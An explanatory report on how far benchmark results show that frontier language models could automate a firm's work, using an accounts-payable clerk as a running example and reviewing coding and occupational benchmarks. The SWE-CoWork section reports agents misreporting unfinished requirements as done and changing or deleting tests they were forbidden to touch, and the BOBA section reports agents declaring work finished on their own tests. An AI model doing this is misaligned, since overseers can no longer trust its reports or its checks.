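# Can frontier language models do any business task reliably? What benchmark success shows about automating a firm's work

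## What the question asks, and the terms needed to answer it

Frontier language models are the most capable text-generating AI systems of their day. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini series are the best known. Early models did little more than answer prompts with text. Developers now also connect them to software that lets them open files, write and run programs, search the web or fill in spreadsheets. The best models do very well on tests of programming, mathematics and other well-defined work. People disagree about whether that success means they could also run the rest of a business, reliably paying suppliers, following company rules and sorting out mix-ups day after day.

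### An accounts-payable clerk's week

An accounts-payable clerk makes sure a company's suppliers get paid. The job looks easy to automate because most of it is done on a computer and much of it is repetitive.

The clerk's routine work is, roughly, to match each invoice to the purchase order that authorised it and to proof that the goods came, enter it in the payables software, and take an early-payment discount where that saves money. AccountingTools' *Payables clerk job description* lists all of these tasks. Some invoices do not go through. TCWGlobal, a staffing firm, mentions duplicate invoices, missing approvals and bills that differ from the supporting records. To settle one of these, the clerk usually has to ask somebody at the supplier or a colleague.

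Accounts-payable clerks spend a good deal of their time asking people questions. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, covers them in a wider profile, *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*. Of the workers who answered its survey, 86% talk on the telephone every day, 67% have daily face-to-face discussions, and 66% describe their contact with other people as constant.

Rules govern all of this work. The clerk codes each document according to company procedure, and in many firms may prepare a payment but not release it, because a second authorised person must do that. The same O*NET profile rates each task's importance. Complying with government and company rules scores 89. Matching order forms with invoices, which an outsider would probably name first, scores 78, the lowest of the thirteen core tasks.

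Some of the work is on no list. One job posting, Simplify's *9726 CLERK, ACCOUNTS PAYABLE*, asks for judgment in "non-routine situations" and for any other miscellaneous duties a supervisor may require, with examples ranging from opening the mail to helping validate suppliers' bank details. Boise State University's *Job Standard for Accounts Payable, Supervisor*, which describes the post above the clerk's, states that it is not an exhaustive list of duties. A clerk who has been at a firm for a year also knows things that no posting would mention, perhaps that one supplier always bills the delivery charge twice, or that the warehouse manager answers texts but never email.

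### Four questions

Suppose somebody shows that a language model can match an invoice to its purchase order. People who discuss a result like that often run four questions together:

1. Can a model do the task once?
2. Does it do the task every time?
3. How much of the firm's work consists of such tasks?
4. Can the pieces run together without a person?

A single correct match shows only that the model can do the task, while reliability means doing it every time. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. The chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. Testers call this measure pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. A clerk handles far more than three invoices. At 99% accuracy, the chance of processing a hundred invoices without a mistake is about 37% if errors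 are independent.

How much that matters depends on the firm and on who checks the work. In O*NET's survey, 81% of bookkeeping clerks called exactness extremely important to the job. Asked about a mistake that nobody could easily correct, 26% said it would be serious and 32% said it would not be serious at all.

Coverage describes how much of the firm's work consists of such tasks. It is the share of a defined body of work that a set of tests touches. Matching is one of 28 tasks in the O*NET profile, which leaves out tasks nobody has written down, and the clerk's job is one of many in the company.

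The remaining issue is how the tasks connect. If the clerk codes an invoice to the wrong account, the error ends up in the month's accounts, and a missed duplicate ends up in the payment run. Anthropic warns that mistakes can also propagate and compound in agents that work through many steps. At present the clerk coordinates the tasks by noticing when something looks odd, deciding what can wait and knowing whom to call. How much of this can be automated depends on the company's rules as well as the model's ability. A company that requires a second person to release payments has decided to keep a person in that step, however good the software becomes.

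### Agents, benchmarks and self-contained tasks

An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model uses a tool, receives the result and chooses the next step, repeating this until it stops or runs out of time. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, files and memory and sets limits on time and money. A test of an agent therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and a poor scaffold can make a good model perform worse.

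Brand and Burnham (2026) suspected a case of this in APEX-Agents, which sets tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. It was one of three tests of office and freelance work that they reviewed in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The APEX-Agents scaffold offered models 79 tools, many of which merely wrapped well-known Python tools that the models could probably have used better directly.

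A benchmark, such as APEX-Agents, is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading, which lets testers compare models. Models vary from one attempt to the next, so careful testers run each task several times. The usual headline figure is pass@1, the average share of single attempts that succeed. A more generous figure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k is reasonable for a programmer who can try five proposed fixes and keep the one that works, but it is no use to a clerk who is about to send money. A benchmark has reached saturation when the top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates the models.

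A task family is a group of tasks that require similar skills and that a tester can check in a similar way. Fixing bugs is one family, and handling refunds, cancellations and complaints for a shop might be another. If a model fixes fifty bugs, that is decent evidence that it can fix another, but people disagree over how much it shows about the model's ability to handle refunds.

Most benchmark tasks are also self-contained, meaning that the instructions and files hold everything the model needs to complete them without asking anyone. In one task from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, the model plays an account manager at a medical-equipment manufacturer and must prepare a quote in Excel for a possible client. It gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices. It can look up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, but it cannot call the client to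 ask what they meant.

The same limit holds for all three benchmarks that Brand and Burnham reviewed. The model gets one fixed prompt and returns one set of outputs, without the back-and-forth in which people settle what they want. The tasks are also separate from a company's general policies, processes and strategy. APEX-Agents does include duplicate files and unrelated, half-finished projects, which make the right document harder to find. But that document still exists, whereas a clerk who cannot find a delivery note is often looking for one that nobody wrote.

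### Three ways of grading

The cheapest grader is an automatic test, a program that checks the result. In SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the agent must fix a reported bug in a real Python project. Its fix passes only if the tests that used to fail now succeed and no other test breaks. A good automatic test checks the actual outcome rather than the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the test should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

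Automatic tests are fast and repeatable, but they can misjudge solutions their designers didn't anticipate. In a simulated airline-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the designers had planned for. The test marked it as a failure. Anthropic treats this as a flaw in the test, but an airline might also consider the result a failure.

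For work with no single right answer, testers often write a rubric, a list of separate requirements, and have a person or another language model check the work against each one. In APEX-Agents, for example, a language model checks for each required fact. Rubrics can be used to grade a memo or a financial model, but a language model used as a grader needs to be calibrated against human graders. Rubrics also give partial credit unless the testers require every item to be met. An invoice entry with the right supplier, date and account but the wrong amount meets three of four requirements, even though the supplier would be paid the wrong sum.

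In a human comparison, experts compare a model's work with a professional's work on the same task. GDPval's judges pick the one they prefer or call a tie, which yields a win-or-tie rate. Judges for the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from real freelance projects, decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's, and the share of projects where it is is called the automation rate. Human judgment is slow and expensive, but most testers still treat it as the standard for checking the other methods. However, judges may react to how a document looks, and Brand and Burnham could not establish what was done to make them think like a paying customer instead.

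### The disputed inference

Language models already succeed at coding and at other tasks whose results somebody can test. Therefore they can soon run a firm's operations.

Few people say outright that frontier models can do any business task reliably, but some come close. In *Something big is happening in AI*, a commentary published in February, Shumer (2026) describes telling a model in plain English what app to build, leaving the computer for four hours and coming back to finished work. He writes that what tech workers have just been through "is the experience everyone else is about to have", and he lists law, finance, accounting and customer service among the fields affected. He allows that licensed and heavily regulated work will take longer. Shumer runs an AI company, OthersideAI, so he has an interest in the matter.

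Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, made a similar forecast in the same month. He told the *Financial Times* that most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he expected this partly because he thought growing computing power would let models code better than most human coders.

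In June Suleyman narrowed the claim. On a podcast quoted in CXM World's *Microsoft AI Boss Dials Back Prediction that AI Will Displace White Collar Jobs*, he pointed out that he had said "tasks". *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that he expected AI to help office workers complete their tasks, not to replace their roles altogether. Read that way, the forecast leaves open whether the tasks can run together without a person.

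Claims about job losses don't establish what the models can do, because employment also depends on how quickly firms adopt the technology and what they do with the people it frees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In July 2026 the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, as Fortune (2026) reported.

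Brand and Burnham, who reject the inference, wrote in February 2026 that high scores on the three benchmarks they reviewed "would not imply end-to-end automation of digital professions". They did expect rising scores to go with real usefulness, with people spending less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers who use coding agents already do.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks today's models cannot do all of a firm's work but could help to build models that will. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) called it "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work: "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." Eleven days earlier, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) had predicted AI at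 least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He expects this to happen through AI research, which resembles mathematics in having many results that a computer can check. He argues that models that are good at checkable work will automate that research, which will then produce models that are good at everything else.

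## Coding agents in a simulated software company

Language models are strongest at programming, and testers have studied it more closely than any other kind of work. If skill at one kind of task carries over to the rest of a firm's work, it should carry over first to the other parts of a programmer's job. Those parts include finding out what people want, resolving conflicts between their requests, and making sure the finished program does what they asked.

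### Fixing bugs from a written report

From August 2024 until early 2026, developers of language models usually reported coding skill as a score on SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the code as it was before the project fixed the bug, but it doesn't see the tests that will grade its work.

OpenAI, which had assembled the set, stopped using it in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these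 problems. In one, the hidden tests look for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs in a piece of mathematical software, but the description covers only one of them.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so the leading models had very little room left to improve. A higher score would not have been good evidence of greater ability either, because material from some of the tasks was evidently in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them referred to a detail from the project's later release notes. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the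 accepted fix, or specifics of the problem text, for at least some tasks.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Some of the faults again made models look worse than they were, while others made them look better because the tests checked too little and accepted incomplete fixes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

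The best models can clearly fix most well-described bugs. Scoring a few points higher on these benchmarks would be poor evidence that they can do anything else, partly because programmers ask agents for so much more than bug fixes. Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, collected 4,782 sessions in which working engineers used agents inside JetBrains programming tools. In a third of them, the engineer sent three or more messages. In these longer sessions, engineers asked how the code worked, planned changes, had the agent review or reorganise code, and switched back and forth between these activities. Benchmarks built from bug reports cover a far narrower mix of tasks.

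### Changes that a maintainer would accept

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes go in, may reject a fix that passes its tests if it duplicates existing code, ignores the project's conventions, or repairs a bug in one place but leaves it in another. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) set out to measure whether a maintainer would merge, or accept, an agent's change. They published it for Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin and so has a stake in how people judge such tools.

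Cognition released the current version in October and described it in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, and each spent over 40 hours per task. Some of their grading criteria are blocking, which means a solution that fails any one of them scores zero. A weighted rubric determines the scores of the other solutions. The published score for the previous version was an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

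FrontierCode's instructions are informal on purpose. A task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding benchmark, specifies the required program down to how it must treat the number 1 and the value True. In FrontierCode, the agent has to work out such details from the existing code, as a new contributor would. If the prompt mentions a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, a thorough agent should fix both.

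Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has the highest score in the comparison on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, at 49.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. The comparison omits OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra. These are rubric scores, so 49.1% is not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. Progress is quick, though, as the previous Fable model, 5.1, scored 32.4%.

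Larger and stricter tasks lowered every model's score. The reference solutions in version 2.0 cover 67% more files than those in version 1.1, and Cognition also tightened the criteria. Opus 5.5 dropped from 54.6% to 45.5%, while the Chinese model Kimi K3, which had been only about ten points behind, dropped from 44.2% to 17.7%. Models that score similarly on smaller tasks can evidently differ widely on larger ones.

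For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review fixes written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that had passed the automatic tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. The result is a good reason to discount test scores from that period, but it is weak evidence of how maintainers would judge fixes by Fable 5.2.

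METR also measured whether agents save programmers time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers brought 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed they had been 20% faster. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR suspected that the true saving was larger, because many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and AI probably helped most on those tasks.

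### A company with 26 simulated colleagues

In all of these tests, the agent either has its instructions or can infer them from the code. It has neither option in *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), a benchmark published in November that places the agent in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, each with particular responsibilities and limited knowledge. The benchmark has 101 assignments in 101 real projects, covering 11 programming languages.

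An assignment begins with a short handoff note. The agent has to get the rest of the information it needs from colleagues or the company's records, and some of that information conflicts. Cornelißen (2026) describes the set-up in more detail in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, a German trade article on the benchmark. The note averages just over 200 words. The records include a project board, successive versions of documents, old chats and past code changes. On average, six colleagues hold the crucial requirements. The agent has eight hours to ask its questions, write the code, test it and leave a handover note. A typical reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files.

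Private tests then grade the result. The main measure covers tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the new feature works. An assignment counts as complete only if every test passes.

| Model (November 2026 results) | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

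None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged zero messages to its colleagues, so it obtained only about 2% of the requirements they held.

Finding out what to program accounts for a good deal of the agents' difficulty, but not all of it. Xuan gave two models, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start. Both passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests, but neither completed any more assignments.

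### What went wrong between the question and the handover

The researchers traced Claude Opus 5.5's work requirement by requirement. On average, 93% of its first questions about an item on the project board went to the colleague responsible for that item, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held.

Part of the gap came from agents failing to follow up. Colleagues sometimes replied that they would need a while, and Cornelißen reports that in 153 of 450 such cases the agent never went back to them. Similarly, a payables clerk who emails the right person at a supplier about a missing delivery note, but forgets the matter after being told "I'll look into it", still cannot pay the invoice.

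The agent also failed to correctly implement some requirements that it had already collected. These accounted for 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could link to a requirement. In 49 runs, the agent stopped before finishing the work.

Opus 5.5's handover notes are more worrying for a firm. It reported 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them, or 31%, failed their tests. A manager can assign somebody to work that is reported as unfinished, but if the note lists everything as finished, the manager has to check all of it to find what isn't. Agents also changed or deleted test code in 15 of the 94 assignments that expressly forbade changes to existing tests. Many firms prevent employees from controlling the check on their own work, for example by not letting the person who prepares a payment release it.

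These results call for caution. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays all 26 colleagues, and real colleagues might volunteer more information or answer less patiently. The detailed tracing covers only Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Astra classified its behaviour. The completion rate also doesn't show that the agents did worse than a person would have, since few programmers could add 3,000 lines to an unfamiliar project in eight hours and get every detail right. All-or-nothing grading is harsh too, because a nearly complete feature may need only another hour from a human engineer. The share of tests passed is arguably more useful than the completion rate, except to a firm that hopes to do without such an engineer.

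### The arithmetic of tasks with many parts

An agent can pass 63% of the tests and still complete fewer than 8% of the assignments. Much of the difference comes from multiplying the success rates of a job's parts, as pass^k does for repeated attempts at the same job. If a job has six independent parts and each succeeds 63% of the time, all six succeed about 6% of the time.

| Chance that each part succeeds | All 6 parts succeed | All 20 parts succeed |
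|---|---|---|
| 63% | 6% | 0.01% |
| 79% | 24% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 74% | 36% |
| 99% | 94% | 82% |

A model can therefore have a respectable average score and still finish very few jobs. Because the success rates for each part multiply, small gains per part also bring large gains in finished jobs once those rates are high. Raising the rate from 95% to 99% per part raises the success rate on a twenty-part job from about one in three to about four in five.

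The 6% is close to the completion rates that Xuan found, but that is largely a coincidence, because the parts of a real job are not independent. One misunderstood requirement, or one error that stops the program from starting, can make a dozen tests fail at once. Failures are therefore concentrated in some assignments, while others have none. A 3,000-line change also probably has many more than six parts. With twenty independent parts, each with a 63% chance of success, an agent would complete about one assignment in ten thousand, and the leading models did far better than that.

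Assuming that the parts are independent also leads to the wrong prediction for the experiment with complete requirements. GPT-6 Astra's share of passed tests rose from 63% to nearly 79%. If each assignment had six independent parts, the model's completion rate would have roughly quadrupled, from 6% to 24%, but it stayed at 8 of 101 assignments. The additional passes must have come mostly in assignments where something else was still broken. The average success rate on the parts, which most benchmarks report, is therefore an unreliable guide to how many whole jobs an agent will finish.

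Mistakes can also cause later mistakes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the last, in 140 real projects. The agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time but 51% of those given in chains. When somebody had checked the agents' code, it was not much worse to build on than human code. The problem was mistakes that nobody caught. An agent declared a request done because its own tests passed, and the next request, built on the faulty code, failed about twice as often. Asking the agents to review the code helped little, because their judgments of whether it worked were correct only 53% of the time.

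A modest amount of outside checking helped. When Gupta told the agents once, after a failed request, that the result was wrong and let them try a repair, completion rose from 51% to 59%. Repaired mistakes did no further harm to later requests. This is encouraging for firms that keep people in the process, but it also shows how much an agent's reliability may depend on whoever checks its work.

Agents sometimes write code that works in each part of a system but fails when the parts are combined. *CrossSWE* (Sun, 2026) tests whether agents can make matching changes in several codebases that depend on one another, as when a company alters both its payment service and the website that calls it. Sun checked that none of the benchmark's 171 cases could be solved by changing only some of the codebases. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the five models, succeeded on 58.48% of single attempts. Inconsistency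 between codebases was the most common kind of failure, at 44.2%.

### Why whole-program rewrites succeeded

However, agents did finish some very large projects in 2026. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript code, from one programming language to another in 11 days. The original had about 535,000 lines. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months, according to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). One engineer did most of the work, with a team in support, and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the models helped its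 own staff complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

These projects are more than a hundred times the size of a SWE-CoWork assignment, so length alone cannot explain why agents fail at those assignments. Even at half a million lines, a rewrite is largely self-contained, because the agent can use the old program to answer almost every question about what the new one should do. If a description is unclear, the agent can run the original and see what happens, without waiting for a colleague who has asked for more time.

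An agent can also use the old program to check the new one. It can feed the same input to both, compare the results and correct the new one until they agree, thousands of times if needed. In SWE-CoWork the agent had to write its own tests and guess whether they covered what the private ones would. Complete requirements may have done so little for completion there because the agent still had no independent way to find out that it had built something wrongly. This is an inference, since nobody has run the SWE-CoWork assignments with the private tests open to the agent, but it fits Gupta's finding that outside correction stops a mistake from spreading.

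One engineer supervised half a million lines, which is a remarkable saving of labor, but that engineer also chose the project, knew what a good result would look like and decided when the new version could replace the old. The two rewrites are also successes that people chose to write about, and a firm considering its own would want to know how many others had stalled.

Some of a firm's other work comes with checks of this kind. A payables clerk's ledger has to agree with the bank statement, and an agent could work on a discrepancy until the two matched. But a disputed delivery charge can't be checked by running an earlier version. The clerk has to ask the warehouse, perhaps more than once, to find out whether it was right to pay.

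## Which work the tests cover, and which work people do

A firm that wants to know whether a model could settle a disputed delivery charge needs tests of similar work, and will learn little from a coding benchmark. Dozens of agent benchmarks exist, and several involve offices, customer records and web forms, so it is possible to measure what share of people's work they cover.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, March 2026) makes such a count. It maps 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks onto the work that people in the United States do, to look for gaps in coverage.

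### Sorting work by job and by skill

The map comes from O*NET, a database that covers the tasks of each occupation. O*NET also covers general activities, such as getting information, and rates how important they are to the people who do the job. Wang and colleagues used this material to build two taxonomies, or branching classifications.

The first taxonomy sorts work by domain, the kind of job it belongs to. It divides 23 job families, such as Office and Administrative Support, into occupations, and divides those into single tasks. The computer-based part has 743 occupations and 5,806 task descriptions.

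The second sorts work by skill, meaning what the worker does, whatever the job. Its four broad categories are information input, mental processes, work output and interacting with others. They divide into nine groups and then into 41 skills.

Both taxonomies cover an accounts-payable clerk who matches an order form with an invoice. In the first, the route goes from Office and Administrative Support to bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks, and then to the matching task. In the second, one route probably goes from information input to getting information, and another from mental processes to processing information. Each complete route from top to bottom is called a path. A lawyer looking up a precedent also uses the skill of getting information but is in a different job family.

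The researchers had GPT-5 sort the test tasks because sorting tens of thousands by hand would have taken far too long. The model received each task's instructions with a list of the paths, and picked every path that applied. To save money, the researchers had it label only a sample of 10,288 tasks. They drew tasks from each large benchmark five at a time and stopped when new ones no longer added much.

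Two people then checked 90 of the labelled tasks and agreed with the model on 90.9% of the domain labels and 89.3% of the skill labels. An appendix instead describes three annotators checking 20 tasks from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%. Wang and colleagues do not reconcile the two accounts, but agreement was around 90% in both.

Most of the disagreements came from vaguely worded tasks. "Build a music recommendation system", for example, belongs to media if judged by its purpose and to computing if judged by the work involved. The more often a labeller chooses computing in such cases, the more the tests seem to be about programming.

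### What counts as covered

Coverage is a simple fraction:

coverage = number of different paths that at least one test task maps to ÷ number of paths in the taxonomy

Suppose a taxonomy has five paths. Computing has one, writing programs. Office work has three: matching invoices, coding documents to accounts, and chasing suppliers for missing delivery notes. Management has one, approving payments. A benchmark has 100 tasks. In 99 of them the agent writes a program, and in the other it matches invoices. The tasks fall under two of the five paths, so the benchmark's coverage is 40%.

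The single invoice task is enough for its whole path to count as covered, and it adds as much to the total as the 99 programming tasks do together. Coverage measures which work testers have included, whether or not models can do it, so it would still be 40% if every model failed the invoice task.

The result also depends on how finely one divides the work. If the same benchmark gets credit for whole job families, it covers two of three, or 67%, even though nobody has tested whether a model can follow up with a supplier.

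Wang and colleagues report that the 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the domain taxonomy and 85.4% of the skill taxonomy. They define coverage in terms of complete paths, but they appear to have counted at a coarser level. The first figure matches 13 of the 23 job families, and the second matches 35 of the 41 skills. Nearly all of their figures for single benchmarks also match whole numbers of families or skills. So 56.5% probably means that the benchmarks include at least one task from each of 13 job families. It doesn't show that they test more than half of the 5,806 computer-based tasks.

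The skill figure is higher because one test task can require several skills, and many jobs use the same skill. This also makes the figure weaker evidence. If a test has an agent coordinate with others while planning a trip, coordination also counts as covered for the payables clerk.

The number of tasks in a benchmark is a poor guide to how many kinds of work it covers. WebShop, which tests online shopping, has 12,251 tasks but covers only two job families. GDPval, whose 220 tasks ask for professional documents, covers 11 families and 24 skills, more than any other benchmark in the set. SWE-bench, the larger collection from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn, covers three families and seven skills.

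### Where the test tasks pile up

Coverage doesn't measure how many tasks fall on each path, so Wang and colleagues counted the tasks separately. They found that computer and mathematical work, mostly programming, has by far the most tasks, and they put its share of US employment at 7.6%.

The tests barely cover some other job families, even though people do most of that work on computers. The digital shares below are based on labels from an earlier Claude model, which classified each O*NET task as digital or physical.

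| Job family | Share of the work that is digital | Share of test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues think convenience explains most of this. Testers prefer work that they can describe in a short instruction and check automatically. It may take a year to find out whether a manager was right to drop a supplier, and even then people may disagree.

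The tests also favour two of the 41 skills, getting information and working with computers. Wang and colleagues write that these account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, which add up to 5.5%. In a caption in the same paper, they give the combined share as under 5% and do not explain the mismatch.

Either figure makes the two skills sound rarer than they are. If the shares of all 41 skills add up to 100%, the average share is 2.4%, so working with computers is about average and getting information is above average. Wang and colleagues multiplied the number of workers in each occupation by O*NET's rating of how important the skill is there, and call the result an approximation of relative importance. The shares do not measure hours or the number of people who use a computer at work. If a clerk spent seven hours at a screen and one on the telephone but considered both very important, both would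 count about equally.

Few test tasks fall in the category "interacting with others", which is a more serious gap for a firm. A payables clerk, for example, deals with suppliers and colleagues all day. Agents also seem weaker at this kind of work. Wang and colleagues examined published records of agents' runs and found that the agents did best at mental processes and at producing output. The agents struggled to find information and to coordinate with others, particularly on simpler tasks. The runs are from early 2026 or before, so today's models may do better.

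The sampling method affects all of these shares. Three benchmarks, ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop, hold 68% of the 72,342 tasks but only 14% of the sample. The sample includes just 300 of the 16,833 tasks in WorkArena, which tests routine office work in business software. That was sensible, since thousands of those tasks are much alike, but it makes the shares a better guide to the variety of available tests than to their number. The sample includes only the nine public tasks from the Remote Labor Index, so the count probably understates that benchmark's breadth.

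Benchmarks are also an imperfect guide to what AI companies work on. A company may train its models on thousands of invoices and never publish a benchmark for invoice work.

### Is office administration neglected?

*Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study, gives 3,186 test examples for office and administrative support and 8,622 for computer and mathematical work. Office administration employs 18.2 million Americans and computing employs 5.2 million, so computing has more than nine times as many test examples per worker.

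Even so, 3,186 is a large number, and several of the 43 benchmarks are mainly about office administration. In OfficeBench, agents use several office programs together, and in CRMArena they work with customer records. The benchmarks cover office administration far more than law or management.

The benchmarks mostly test a simplified version of the work people do. Wang and colleagues warn that many benchmarks leave out details of context or procedure that matter in the real job. About 27% of the test tasks call for a single skill. One of the more complex tasks in their analysis is filling in a PDF form with calculated tax credits and checking it. Before an office worker can fill in such a form, somebody may have to ring the client about a missing receipt or find out which of two addresses is current.

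A later benchmark gives some idea of how much this simplification matters. Its easy and hard halves cover the same occupations, but the easy tasks contain fewer conflicts between files and never require a web search. Models scored 26 to 31 points higher on the easy tasks.

### Work that people want to hand over

Li, Feng and colleagues introduced that benchmark in *JobBench* (May 2026). They objected to choosing test tasks by economic value because it treats the agent as a replacement for the worker. They preferred to ask which tasks workers would like to be rid of.

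Li and colleagues started with WORKBank, a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated on a scale of 1 to 5 how much they wanted an AI agent to take over each task in their occupation. They kept the occupations with an average rating above 3, ranked them by total wages, and dropped any task that they could not set and grade on a computer. This left 35 occupations, for which they and experts in each field wrote 130 test tasks.

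The resulting distribution of tasks across fields looks quite different from the one Wang and colleagues found. Business and finance has 30 tasks, office administration has 24 and computing has 19, but law still has only three.

Reporters, for instance, most wanted to hand over fact-checking against reference material. In the matching test, the agent compares several years of water-quality data with federal guidance, works out where pollution exceeded the limits, and prepares material for an article. Tasks come with about four files on average, which may contradict one another.

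Each task has about 36 yes-or-no grading criteria, arranged in chains that follow an expert's reasoning. A chain earns its points only if every criterion in it passes, so an agent that reaches the right number through wrong reasoning gets nothing for that chain. The score is the weighted share of chains passed, not the share of tasks completed.

| Model (results of May 2026, hard half) | All work | Office administration | Computing | Management |
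|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.9 | 47.8 | 39.2 | 38.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.7 | 42.6 | 39.4 | 30.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.9 | 44.8 | 34.6 | 23.5 |

All three models did better at office administration than at computing, which is surprising if one expects them to be strongest at programming. However, each group has only ten hard tasks, and nobody has shown that the two sets are equally difficult for people. The computing group also covers jobs such as statistician, web administrator and user-support specialist, with no category for ordinary programmers. Both companies have since released stronger models.

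All three models did worst on the management group, which the 43 earlier benchmarks barely cover. This result is only weak evidence, because it rests on eight hard tasks.

Li and colleagues kept a task in JobBench only if their trial runs, taken together, had passed more than 90% of its rubrics. This filter removes faulty tasks, but also sound tasks that no current agent can do. JobBench therefore cannot show how much of the work that people want to delegate is still beyond current agents.

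JobBench has no live collaboration either. It includes four tasks for police, fire and ambulance dispatchers, who count as office workers in the US classification. In all four the agent works from files, but a dispatcher's main job is to talk to frightened callers and send help. Li and colleagues strongly advise against using the benchmark to decide whether an AI system can replace workers.

Workers' wishes are also an odd guide to what a firm needs. A clerk who enjoys talking to suppliers may rate that task 1, but a firm that hoped to run without clerks would still need to automate it.

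To see where research and investment go, Li and colleagues also sorted 3,516 abstracts of papers on AI agents and the descriptions of 2,283 AI companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator. The companies leaned more towards customer service and financial management than the researchers did. Commercial effort may well be broader than published benchmarks suggest.

### What people use Claude for

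Usage records also show which work people do with models. Anthropic samples sessions with its Claude models and uses a classifier to match them to O*NET tasks. The latest edition of its Economic Index, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), put computer and mathematical work at roughly 30% of use, compared with 4% of US employment. Management accounted for 4% of sessions and 7% of employment.

These shares are based on the task, not the person's job. Managers made up 23% of respondents to a survey linked to the records, so they evidently use Claude a good deal, but mostly for things other than managing. An accounts manager who has Claude write a script to clean up a spreadsheet would count under computing, so some of the 30% is probably office work done with code. Wang and colleagues concede a similar point about tests, since an agent that can program can use that ability in many other jobs.

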